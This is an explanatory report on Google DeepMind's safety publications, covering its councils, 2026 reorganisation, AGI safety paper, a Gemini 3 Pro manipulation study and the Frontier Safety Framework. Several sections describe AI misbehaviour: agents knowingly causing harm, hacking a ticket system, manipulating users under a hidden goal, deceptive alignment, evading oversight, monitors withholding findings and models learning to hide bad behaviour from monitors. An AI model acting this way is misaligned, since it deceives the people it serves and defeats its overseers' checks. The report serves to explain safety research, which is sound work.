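# Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety hub as a source on AI safety

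## What is the hub, and who stands behind it?

Google DeepMind is Google's main AI laboratory and develops the Gemini models. Google formed it in April 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London laboratory founded in 2010, with Google Brain, a research group at the company's California headquarters.

When it announced the merger, Google DeepMind (2023) promised faster progress in AI and more capable systems, built "safely and responsibly". The lab uses the Responsibility and Safety section of its website to explain how it intends to build them that way. In a July 2026 directory of the site, Google DeepMind calls the section a "strategic hub" for governance, risk reduction and ethics. The hub consists of a standing page titled Responsibility & Safety and the blog posts in the category of the same name. The more detailed documents are on a frontier safety page elsewhere on the site.

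Four terms recur in this material. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive tasks. A frontier model is one of a developer's most capable general-purpose AI models. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Misalignment is an AI system knowingly acting against what its developers intend. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), its yearly account of its responsible-AI work, gives attackers using AI against critical infrastructure as an example of misuse and AI systems deceiving their users as an example of misalignment.

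The lab's main safety commitment is the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), a published set of protocols for detecting and reducing severe risks from frontier models. The FSF sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). A model that reaches a CCL may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. In April 2026 the lab added a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for harm that is significant but not severe.

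As of 29 July 2026, Google DeepMind's frontier-safety page lists four versions of the FSF: 1.0 (17 May 2024), 2.0 (4 February 2025), 3.0 (22 September 2025) and 3.1 (17 April 2026). The page also offers two kinds of document on individual models. A model card is a short public summary of a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. A safety report is longer and gives the model's test results against the FSF. The frontier-safety page is the place to start for evidence about a particular model, because the standing page has no test results.

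### What the standing page covers

Google DeepMind's standing page, *Responsibility & Safety*, is an overview for the general public. The version online on 24 November 2026 opens with governance, describing two internal councils and teams for technical safety, ethics, governance, security and public engagement. It then points to recent research, including security protocols "on the path to AGI", a benchmark for the factual accuracy of language models, and a study of advanced AI assistants. The page covers the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) in one sentence.

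In the next section, on security and privacy, Google DeepMind writes that it invests in ways to limit misuse of deployed models and in research on the capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger security. It also describes a risk specific to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. An agent that helps someone continuously and without prompting also collects a lot of data about that person, which others could misuse. The lab says it is responding by investing in privacy-preserving infrastructure and models and adapting the techniques for Gemini. The page gives no details of the techniques and no date for the work.

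The rest is about partnerships and education. Google DeepMind says it established the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safe development of frontier models, in 2023; Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI were the other founders. It also helped to found the Partnership on AI, which brings together academics, charities and companies. Other items have little to do with risk. The lab runs the AlphaFold Server, which gives scientists access to its protein-structure model, and it supports work on antimicrobial resistance and the Deep Learning Indaba, a grassroots AI education effort in Africa. It also created Experience AI with the Raspberry Pi Foundation to prepare teachers to teach 11-to-14-year-olds about AI. Educators in 130 countries have used the programme since April 2023. The foundation hopes to reach more than 2 million young people in Europe, the Middle East and Africa with $10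 million from Google.org, Google's charitable arm.

Apart from dates, every figure on the page concerns education. There is no number for safety reviews, tests or staff.

### How much of the blog concerns safety

The blog category is just as broad. It includes the posts that announce new versions of the FSF, but in July 2026 Google DeepMind also gave the "Responsibility & Safety" label to a post on ATL Saathi, an education programme for India. In September 2026, that post was the only one of the top six on the blog's list of latest posts to have the label. The lab applies the label to responsible conduct in a wide sense, so counting labelled posts would overstate its output on safety.

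Counting by subject gives a better idea. The blog's feed, a machine-readable list of posts, has no category labels, so the only way to sort the entries is by title and description. Between 4 December 2025 and 16 June 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) published 56 posts in the feed. Five of them are plainly about safety:

- the deepening of the lab's partnership with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models (December 2025)
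- Gemma Scope 2, a set of open tools for studying what happens inside language models (December 2025)
- research on harmful manipulation by AI (March 2026)
- a $10 million funding call for research on the safety of systems with many interacting agents (June 2026)
- a plan for securing the lab's internal systems against its own AI agents (June 2026)

That makes 9%. Three more posts are borderline: one on tools that show how a piece of content was made, one on a wider partnership with the UK government, and one on a benchmark for factual accuracy. Counting them raises the share to 14%. Someone else might sort a few posts differently, and a product announcement can include a safety section that its title doesn't mention, but no reasonable sorting would make safety a large part of the blog. Seven posts in May 2026 alone were about Co-Scientist, the lab's AI research assistant, or scientists who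 had used it.

Version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework, the lab's main safety commitment, came out on 17 April 2026, but no title or description in the feed mentions it. Someone who followed the lab only through its feed would have missed the revision.

### Where else the lab publishes

Safety material from Google DeepMind also appears in at least four other places, including the safety researchers' Medium blog, which explains their papers in more technical language than the hub uses. The researchers also post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for specialists in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend. Posts there tend to be less polished. They include research updates, work in progress and sometimes disappointing results, with replies from other researchers underneath. The DeepMind Institute has a separate site for essays.

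Google's company blog carries announcements that concern Google as a whole or come from its top management. Richardson and King (2026) introduced the yearly report there in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*; Laurie Richardson runs trust and safety for all of Google, and Helen King is the vice president for responsibility at Google DeepMind. But the two blogs are not clearly separated. In October 2026, the company blog carried the safety post on Gemini 4 Argon, a frontier model from the lab, though a reader could fairly have expected to find it on the hub. If the hub has nothing on a subject, the lab may still have published on it elsewhere.

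### The two councils

According to the standing page, two internal groups handle most of the governance. One, the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC), reviews the lab's research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles, Google's published standards for its AI work, and advises the teams concerned. According to Google DeepMind, Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and King co-chair it. Google revised the AI Principles in 2025, so the standard the RSC applied to a project depends on the date of the review.

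The AGI Safety Council has a narrower job. It works with the RSC to protect the lab's processes, systems and research against extreme risks that powerful AGI systems could pose in the future. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and the lab's chief AGI scientist, leads the council.

Google DeepMind names no members of either council beyond these three people. It does not say how many projects the councils review, or give any case in which a review changed or stopped one. It also does not say whether either council can block a release, which is probably what an outsider would most want to know. It describes the RSC as a body that "evaluates" work while "advising and partnering with" teams, which suggests an advisory role but does not rule out a veto.

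A body not mentioned on the standing page may well have the power to stop a release. In its February 2026 report, Google describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind "which approves model releases" and so can presumably refuse them. Applications that Google builds on the models are reviewed separately. Google does not explain in that passage who sits on the forum or whether it has to follow the RSC's advice.

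The same passage introduces the AGI Futures Council, which is easy to confuse with Legg's AGI Safety Council. Its members come from Google's senior management and the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. They advise management and the board on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI, including technical safety and security. This council is also advisory, but it advises the board directly, a role the standing page does not attribute to the RSC or the AGI Safety Council.

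The standing page and the report's passage on governance forums together name four bodies, and none appears in both. The two accounts do not contradict each other, but an outsider cannot tell from them how an objection from Legg's council would reach the people who approve a launch. Anyone who describes the lab's governance from the hub alone will also leave out the only body with a stated power of approval.

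### The reorganisation of August and September 2026

Google had moved its responsibility staff before. In April 2024, it announced in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in its research division would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". It had recently placed other responsibility teams in a central trust and safety group.

In 2026 the leadership changed first. On 5 August, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and Demis Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026) that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, which he had co-founded and led from the start. He became the lab's chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, according to a Bloomberg story published in The Straits Times as *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026).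 In a message quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), he wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that handing over daily operations would leave him time for "the big picture".

Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the lab's chief technology officer, took over running the lab. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that he became senior vice president of the unit and reports to Pichai. Jeff Dean, the lab's chief scientist, left the same day to found a company with three colleagues. A Google spokesperson said the two moves were unconnected.

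Staff in London were shocked, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), and wondered whether Hassabis had been promoted or demoted and whether power was passing to California. The press attributed the change mainly to competition. The strongest version of Gemini was months late, several leading researchers had gone to rivals, and The Straits Times described Kavukcuoglu as under pressure to deliver results quickly. There was also a dispute over responsibility. Axios noted that several employees had publicly said they resigned over an April deal that lets the US military use Google's technology. The lab's new head therefore started with strong reasons to ship models faster, but none of this shows that safety work lost ground in August.

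The second change bears more directly on the hub. In late August, Erin Woo of the *Wall Street Journal* reported, based on an internal email, that Google was moving the lab's AI responsibility unit of roughly 90 people into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Later coverage added little and is best read as repeating her report. The fullest summary is *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), from the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), from the technology trade paper DIGITIMES, places the move in early September, as part of a wider reorganisation.

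The unit tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically. According to Shopifreaks, staff told managers that the transfer would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in the lab, but managers turned them down. DIGITIMES mentions a related worry that the unit would become worse at spotting risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech, which campaigns for whistleblowers, also covered the story in *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

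Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would make them better able to shape safety across its models and products. This has some merit, because a central team can apply one standard to Search, Gemini and other products, whereas a team inside the lab mostly sees the lab's own work. But the reply does not address the complaint about independence. A testing team that answers to the lobbying division may come under pressure over findings that would embarrass the company in front of legislators. On access, the staff were making the same argument Google had made in 2024, when it moved responsibility teams into the lab so that they would be near the models.

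The change is smaller than the headlines suggest in one respect, because safety governance and public policy already shared a boss inside the lab. According to Stanford's profile *Tom Lue*, online in May 2026, Lue was the lab's vice president of frontier AI global affairs and oversaw its legal, public policy and frontier safety and governance teams. But the staff stood to lose their place in the same organisation as the people who train Gemini.

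### Which statements still hold

Google DeepMind's standing page, dated 24 November 2026, still lists the same leaders for both councils more than two months after the planned transfer. Those statements can be treated as the lab's current account of itself. The page names no chief executive, so the change of chief executive required no correction, and the passages on partnerships and education do not depend on who holds which role.

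The sentence about "world class teams" for safety, ethics and governance needs more caution because the page does not mention the transfer, so readers cannot tell which of those teams still work inside the lab. King's position is also unclear, because Google DeepMind still calls King "our" vice president for responsibility without saying whether the job or its staff now belong to global affairs. Google's description of the Launch Review forum dates from February 2026, before any of these changes, so it is safe to cite only with that date.

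## What does the hub publish, and how does it describe the risks of AGI?

The hub's fullest statement on the risks of AGI is a blog post, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, by Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025). It was published on 2 April 2025, more than a year before the reorganisation. Rohin Shah heads AGI safety and alignment at the lab, and his co-authors include Shane Legg. The post summarises a long technical paper published the same day, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025).

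Dragan and colleagues begin with the possible benefits of AGI, such as faster medical diagnoses and personalised lessons. They are "optimistic about AGI's potential", but add that "even a small possibility of harm must be taken seriously". They present the risks as serious but manageable if developers plan ahead.

### AGI, severe harm and the assumptions behind the plan

The two documents define AGI differently, so it matters which one a quoted definition comes from. The post defines it as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". In the paper, Shah and colleagues set a much higher threshold, which they call Exceptional AGI. Such a system matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They take this definition from an earlier scale of AGI levels, where it is Level 4.

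The paper deals only with severe harm, meaning incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". Human extinction would count, but a fatal self-driving car crash would not, because fatal crashes already happen regularly. Shah and colleagues leave society to judge the cases in between.

For most technologies, Google DeepMind's researchers recommend releasing a product in stages, watching for problems and fixing them. When the harm could be severe, they consider it too dangerous to wait for the first case. They cite the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had to use theory to rule out the possibility that a nuclear weapon would ignite the atmosphere. However, early precautions based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless or even counterproductive.

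To decide which precautions are worth preparing, Shah and colleagues assume that developers will go on building AI in broadly the current way, and add four beliefs about where that leads:

- AI need not stop at human ability. People will struggle to check the work of systems more capable than themselves, so AI will have to help with the checking.
- The timing is very uncertain, but powerful AI by 2030 is plausible. Safety methods should therefore fit into today's training process and be ready at short notice.
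- AI that automates research could speed up the development of better AI, which would speed up research again. Developers might then have very little time to react.
- Progress will be roughly continuous, without large jumps in general ability unless inputs such as computing power and research effort also jump. Researchers can therefore test their methods on each generation of models and leave the most distant capabilities for later.

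The lab's approach depends most on the belief in continuity, because continuity lets it learn by trial. But Shah and colleagues define continuity relative to inputs, not calendar time. If automated research multiplied the inputs within a few months, each step could still be small but leave almost no time for testing. They respond that AI could take on more of the safety work, which means trusting some AI systems to check others. They acknowledge that a misaligned monitor might withhold what it finds.

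### Four areas of risk

Shah and colleagues sort risks by cause, because the cause largely determines the remedy. Besides misuse and misalignment, they name mistakes and structural risks. A misaligned system causes harm knowingly, whereas in a mistake, which the blog post calls an "accident", the system does not realise its actions will cause harm. Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. These categories can overlap, as when a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of the lab.

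In the paper's example of a mistake, an AI agent running a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line, burns it out and causes a power cut. Better information would have prevented this. It would be misalignment if the agent knew about the maintenance, and knew that its developers would not want the line overloaded, but sent the power anyway because its training had rewarded it for meeting demand. The power cut would be the same, but better information would not have prevented it.

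An investigator would have trouble telling misalignment from a mistake without some way to establish what the agent knew. The definition of misalignment makes this harder because Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly, to include a model with an "instinctive" bias and a model whose training has led it to believe sincerely that a harmful action is good. The blog post defines misalignment more loosely, as pursuing a goal different from what people intended. Its example is an AI that, when asked to buy cinema tickets, hacks the ticketing system to get seats that other people already hold.

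The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones, and severe harm from human mistakes is already extremely unlikely. They leave out structural risks because addressing them often takes new norms or institutions, which a single developer cannot create.

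The first of these decisions is easier to accept than the second. Testing catches many mistakes, though it may catch fewer once agents run systems as complicated as a power grid. Structural risks are out of scope because they are hard for a developer to address, but readers can't infer from this how likely those risks are.

### Two lines of defence against misalignment

Google DeepMind plans to counter misuse by finding out whether a model has dangerous abilities and, if so, keeping them from people who would abuse them. The Frontier Safety Framework puts this plan into practice. Misalignment needs a different approach, because keeping bad users out does not help when the harm comes from the model itself.

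The first line of defence is to train a model that pursues the right goals. Trainers must tell good answers from bad ones, which gets difficult once the model knows more than they do. Dragan and colleagues illustrate this with Move 37, a move by the lab's Go program AlphaGo that even expert players did not at first recognise as good. Shah and colleagues propose "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people judge AI. In one version, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. If one copy slips in a subtle error, the other has a reason to expose it.

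The researchers then use good judgements in training, but a model that behaves well in training may still behave badly in unfamiliar situations. So they also search for cases where it fails, for instance by having automated systems attack it, and train on those.

The second line of defence is meant to work even if all this has failed. Developers treat the model like an untrusted employee, limiting its access, logging its actions and running it in isolated environments. A monitoring system that needs little computation checks everything the model does and passes suspicious cases to a more capable system that needs more. Shah and colleagues warn against using the monitor's results to train the model, since the model could learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

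"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" (April 2025) describes its whole plan as a research agenda with many open problems. According to the paper, developers could still argue at the time that their models were incapable of severe harm even if the models tried to cause it, but this argument "may stop applying soon". The paper describes an argument based on understanding a model's inner workings as still far off.

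### Objections to the paper

The paper appeared while governments and companies were competing to build AGI first. According to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025), it highlighted a rift between people who wanted above all to beat China and researchers who urged caution. This competition exposes the plan's largest gap, which is that an attacker can bypass one developer's safeguards by using another developer's less secure system. Shah and colleagues concede this, and write that governance is "equally if not more important" than the technical work they describe.

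Sceptics of AGI research also doubt that the concept is defined well enough to study. The paper names a specific level of ability in response, but "a wide range of non-physical tasks" is not a test that anyone could run, so the doubt still applies to predictions of when AGI will arrive. A better reply, also in the paper, is that its four risk areas apply to harms from AI in general. A developer can restrict an agent's access to a power grid without settling whether the agent counts as AGI, so the doubt is a much weaker objection to the proposed defences.

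Shah, the paper's first author, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will by default develop goals disastrously at odds with human ones. According to Wiblin, most people in AI safety expect this to happen unless developers work very hard to prevent it. Shah's view is consistent with the paper, which recommends that developers prepare for severe risks before they look likely. The paper's long treatment of misalignment therefore does not imply that he considers catastrophe the normal outcome.

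Shah also told Wiblin that safety work is slow inside a company partly because a lab has to produce a single model that meets perhaps a hundred requirements at once. He said a change that improves safety can unexpectedly make the model worse at meeting other requirements.

Other critics could fairly say that the paper focuses too much on the near term. Shah and colleagues defer work on the new risks that superintelligence would bring, and favour methods that fit current AI development over slower research such as the mathematical theory of agents. They defend this as the right main strategy for a frontier developer, while recommending that others invest in the slower work. This defence again depends on the assumption that AI abilities will improve without sudden jumps. If abilities did jump, the new risks would arrive before the research on them.

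### An experiment on manipulation

The hub also reports experiments. In March 2026, Helen King announced one of the largest in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026). Her announcement is based on *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a paper by lab researchers Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026). The researchers define manipulation as persuasion that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts.

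The team ran nine studies on Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,749 were in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. Each participant gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic and then gave a final opinion.

About a third of the participants learned from static cards that favoured one side. The others chatted for at least five exchanges with Gemini, which the researchers had given a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. In one version, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people or invent information.

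Afterwards, participants could act on their opinions. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition or donate part of a small bonus ($3 in the United States) to a non-profit. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000, or a local equivalent, between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a real bonus on their choice or ask to see a financial adviser. In the health studies, they compared two food supplements, and could give up some of their bonus for a trial or ask to see a health adviser. The researchers had invented the non-profits, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

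The table shows how the two chat versions compared with the cards. "No clear effect" means the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the three groups.

| Subject | Strengthened an existing opinion | Changed sides | Signed a petition or asked for advice | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both chats beat the cards | Both chats beat the cards | Both chats beat the cards | No clear effect |
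| Finance | Both chats beat the cards; explicit manipulation did best | Both chats beat the cards | No clear effect | Both chats beat the cards |
| Health | The chat without explicit manipulation did worse than the cards | Explicit manipulation beat the other chat and the cards | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Gemini was most effective on finance and least effective on health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its health safeguards may have made its conversations duller, and participants did rate it as more repetitive and less helpful on health. The health cards, which the researchers presented as focus group reviews, were also unusually persuasive, which would make the chats look weaker by comparison.

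The researchers also used another language model to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when they had told it to manipulate, and in 8.8% when they had given it only the goal. Manipulative tactics can therefore appear without a request for them, though 8.8% is not a rate for everyday use because the model still had a hidden goal.

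Using these tactics more often did not reliably bring more success. On public policy, the two chats worked about equally well, although one used the tactics more than three times as often. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. These links are exploratory and do not establish cause. For example, Gemini may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting.

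India differed significantly from the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The researchers pooled the experimental groups for this analysis, so the differences may partly reflect how readily people in each country act on any persuasive material. They are still a good reason not to apply British or American results to India.

The experiment gives solid evidence that talking to Gemini 3 Pro can shift opinions on finance and policy more than reading one-sided cards can, but much weaker evidence that manipulation was the reason. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts every change of opinion, including those caused by a good argument. The experiment covered only text conversations with one person at a time, over small sums, so its results don't extend to propaganda campaigns or to a companion chatbot that someone has used for months.

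King acknowledges that behaviour in the laboratory does "not necessarily predict real-world behaviors", but in the same paragraph calls the method the first validated toolkit for measuring this kind of manipulation "in the real world". The post leaves out the paper's rates of 30.3% and 8.8%, the differences between countries, and the finding that more manipulation often brought no more success. It opens with an example of an AI using fear to push someone into a bad health decision, although fear was associated with less persuasion in the policy conversations and Gemini did worst on health.

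King links the work to an exploratory Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation in the Frontier Safety Framework. The lab also released the materials for running such studies, so other researchers can check the method on other models.

### Tools, partnerships, funding and policy

Other posts announce things the lab has made, joined or funded. The Gemma Scope 2 tools, from December 2025, support research on models' inner workings, which the AGI safety paper described as still too immature for practical use. The deeper partnership with the UK AI Security Institute, announced the same month, involves a government body in work that the lab would otherwise do alone.

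In June 2026, Google DeepMind and partners announced a $10 million call for multi-agent safety research. The call is a step towards addressing the structural risks that the 2025 paper left out, but it mainly supports research and does not create the institutions that Shah and colleagues thought such risks require. Another June post is titled *Securing the future of AI agents*.

The hub also publishes policy positions, such as a July 2026 post on bioresilience, society's ability to withstand biological threats. Bioresilience is close to what the AGI safety paper calls societal readiness, which means strengthening defences so that an attacker who gets hold of a dangerous AI system can do less damage with it.

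### Has the tone changed since 2025?

Urgency has grown, but mostly outside the hub. In April 2025 Dragan and colleagues wrote that AGI "could be here within the coming years". King's March 2026 post is just as calm in tone and does not mention AGI. It discusses the benefits of honest persuasion alongside the dangers of manipulation, much as the earlier post discussed better medicine alongside the risks of AGI.

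Demis Hassabis, then still chief executive, used more dramatic language in May 2026. He told Google's developer conference that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity" and that society had only a few years left to prepare for AGI, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI transforms the world faster than people can follow. Hassabis thought AGI could come within four years or even sooner. His forecast differed little from that of the safety paper, which had already called 2030 plausible.

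With the DeepMind Institute, which opened on 16 September 2026, the lab has made this urgency a regular part of what it publishes. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) described the institute as a forum for researchers from inside and outside the company. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) summed up the lab's message as "AGI is close".

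On the DeepMind Institute's home page, the summary of the introduction by Legg, James Manyika and Hassabis reads, "As we near AGI, we urgently need interdisciplinary thinking". *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind* (2026), an article on the French site Developpez.com, reports that the institute's directors concede the technology still lacks consistency and creativity. It also quotes Hassabis on a "non-zero" probability of disaster.

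The clearest comparison is with *The case for reasoning transparency*, because Shah and Dragan wrote it. The essay is about the "chain of thought", the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, which people can read for signs that the model is scheming or deceiving them. The 2025 paper included making a model explain its reasoning in a list of safer design choices. The 2026 essay is devoted to the subject, and its summary is "We must strive to keep that window open." Shah and Dragan had already described deceptive AI in 2025, but the essay adds the worry that developers could lose one of their ways of detecting it.

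The proposed remedies have also become more concrete. The 2025 post ended with a general call for a "coordinated international approach to governance". 24matins' *Google DeepMind lance un institut dédié aux enjeux de l’AGI* (2026) reports that the institute's first essays include proposals for independent tests and, if necessary, a coordinated slowdown of frontier models. A slowdown would need agreement among competitors, so it goes well beyond the technical safeguards in the safety paper.

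Some of the essays are hopeful. In *Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026), Cave, a Cambridge academic, uses the motto "Averting apocalypse is not enough" and wants people to decide what kind of society AGI should help to build. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (2026), Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika suggest that AGI may arrive as a society of many agents instead of a single mind. If they are right, the structural risks that the lab set aside in 2025 would become central.

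The institute's essays carry less authority than the hub's posts. According to a disclaimer on the institute's site, the essays reflect their authors' own ideas and "should not be read as Google's official view". This applies even to the pieces by Hassabis and Legg, so if one of them calls for a slowdown, that does not commit the company to slowing down.

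## What does the Frontier Safety Framework promise, and what do the reports show?

Unlike the institute's essays, the Frontier Safety Framework commits Google, although many of its promises leave the company room to decide. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers severe risks in four areas. Three are kinds of misuse: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks, cyber attacks, and harmful manipulation. The fourth combines misalignment with machine-learning research and development (ML R&D), because AI that speeds up AI research could weaken society's ability to manage every other AI risk.

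### How the thresholds differ

To set a CCL, Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. The CCL for CBRN risks is "CBRN uplift level 1". A model reaches it if it can give people with low to medium resources enough help, compared with a world without generative AI, to increase the expected harm on a severe scale.

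The CBRN TCL covers the same people and the same kind of help, but with less harmful attacks. A model that reaches the TCL still needs safeguards and a risk assessment, but Google adjusts them to the smaller danger.

An alert threshold is set just below a CCL. A model that crosses it might reach the CCL before Google's next full assessment. A TCL, by contrast, marks a danger in its own right, though a smaller one than a CCL does.

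| Area | A model reaches the CCL when it... | TCL | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | CBRN uplift | 2+ |
| Cyber | helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | None | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | can substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a reasonable result | None | 2+ |
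| ML R&D: acceleration | has helped to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | Stealth and situational awareness | 3 |
| ML R&D: automation | can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Stealth and situational awareness | 4 |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* explains that AI research has two CCLs because either ability could raise the risk without the other. Unusually, the acceleration CCL depends on what has already happened, not on what a model could do. Google can confirm that a model has reached it only after AI progress has sped up, so the alert threshold matters more for this CCL than for any other.

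### From testing to release

The process has five steps. Google first identifies risks, drawing on its models' abilities and tendencies and on outside research, and describes specific scenarios in which harm could occur. This work has produced the four areas so far, and Google can add more.

Google DeepMind then assesses how dangerous a model would be without safeguards, which it calls the inherent risk assessment. It mainly uses "early warning evaluations", which test for the abilities that the scenarios require. Google tries to give the model suitable software tools and enough computing power, since a weak test would make the model look safer than it is. A new frontier model needs a full assessment before its first release outside the company. For later versions, Google first checks whether the model has improved enough to undermine the earlier conclusions, and repeats the full assessment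 only if it has.

The third step is mitigation. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google estimates how close it is to the CCL and draws up a response plan. Most plans combine security measures with deployment measures. Security measures stop people from stealing or altering the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Deployment measures, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or checking users' identities, make the released model harder to abuse. If Google considers the risk acceptable and the CCL still distant, it may move the alert threshold instead. This makes sense when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also lets Google respond to a warning by changing the threshold that triggered it. Version 3.1 does not require Google to announce the change.

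Fourth, Google assesses the remaining risk. It tests the safeguards, for instance by having people try to break them, and considers the size of the release and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. For a model at a CCL, it must also prepare a safety case, which is a reviewable argument that the severe risk is now acceptably low.

Google DeepMind also takes competitors' models into account, reasoning that if a similar model with weaker safeguards is already public, releasing another adds little risk. That is fair for a single release, but if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest.

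In the last step, a model that reaches no threshold counts as acceptable. If it reaches one, "the appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before Google releases the model externally. For ML R&D and misalignment risks, but not for misuse, this rule also covers high-risk uses inside Google, such as automating AI research or building security systems, because a misaligned model could do harm without leaving the company.

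### What Security Level 2+ adds

The security levels come from RAND, an American research organisation that has ranked protections for model weights by the kind of attacker they should withstand. Google DeepMind adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not its lists of specific measures. Google also added Level 2+, which extends RAND's Level 2 with protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state.

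Level 2+ "may include" background checks for staff with sensitive access, a dedicated insider-risk team, isolated environments for handling untrusted data, and security staff who look for intruders around the clock. Because these are examples, two companies could both claim Level 2+ with different protections.

The choice is most debatable for cyber risks. Google concedes that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyber attacks, yet Level 2+ is not designed to keep states out. It argues that automated defences and social adaptation would limit the damage from a stolen model, so the benefit of stronger security would probably not outweigh the harm to innovation. This argument depends on defenders adapting quickly enough after a theft, and the framework contains no estimate of how long that would take.

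### Four versions in two years

Google DeepMind was the third frontier AI company to adopt a safety framework, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in the newsletter Frontier Risk. Its author works at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, but wrote in a personal capacity.

Version 1.0, from May 2024, had CCLs for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and ML R&D. In version 2.0, from February 2025, the lab recommended a security level for each CCL and added a section on deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control while appearing to cooperate. Later in 2025, the lab assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro for deceptive alignment and for CBRN, cyber and ML R&D risks, and found that it reached no CCL.

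Version 3.0, from September 2025, added the CCL for harmful manipulation and kept misalignment as a separate, exploratory area. The study of Gemini 3 Pro's persuasive abilities was meant to inform the harmful manipulation CCL.

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind merged misalignment with ML R&D and introduced TCLs and Level 2+. The merger gave misalignment its first formal process for safeguards and release decisions. The framework now addresses deception mainly through the stealth and situational awareness TCL, which covers a model that understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

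A drawback of the merger is that a model reaching this threshold needs no safety case, because the threshold is only a TCL. Misalignment gets the stronger treatment only once a model also reaches one of the ML R&D CCLs. Google expects misalignment to become a severe risk at about that level of ability. If a model became good at deception before it became good at AI research, the framework would underrate the risk.

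### Commitments, recommendations and discretion

The firmest commitments in version 3.1 concern procedure:

- Google assesses a new frontier model against the thresholds before its first external release.
- A model that has reached a TCL or CCL goes out only after an internal body accepts the remaining risk, and a CCL also requires a safety case.
- Once a model reaches the stealth TCL, Google reassesses its misalignment risk periodically, including the risk from high-risk internal use.
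- Google reviews the framework, and its own compliance with it, at least once a year.

Even the first of these has an exception, which lets Google skip the full assessment for a small, low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the internal body accepts the risk.

The security levels are recommendations, which Google DeepMind presents as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply". It believes they will work only if the whole field adopts them. Google may apply a lower level if it judges its existing security adequate, for example because it matches the protection that other developers give to similar models. It may also decide that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks. For the automation CCL, Google recommends Level 4 but stresses that the whole field must adopt it, and does not promise to reach that level alone.

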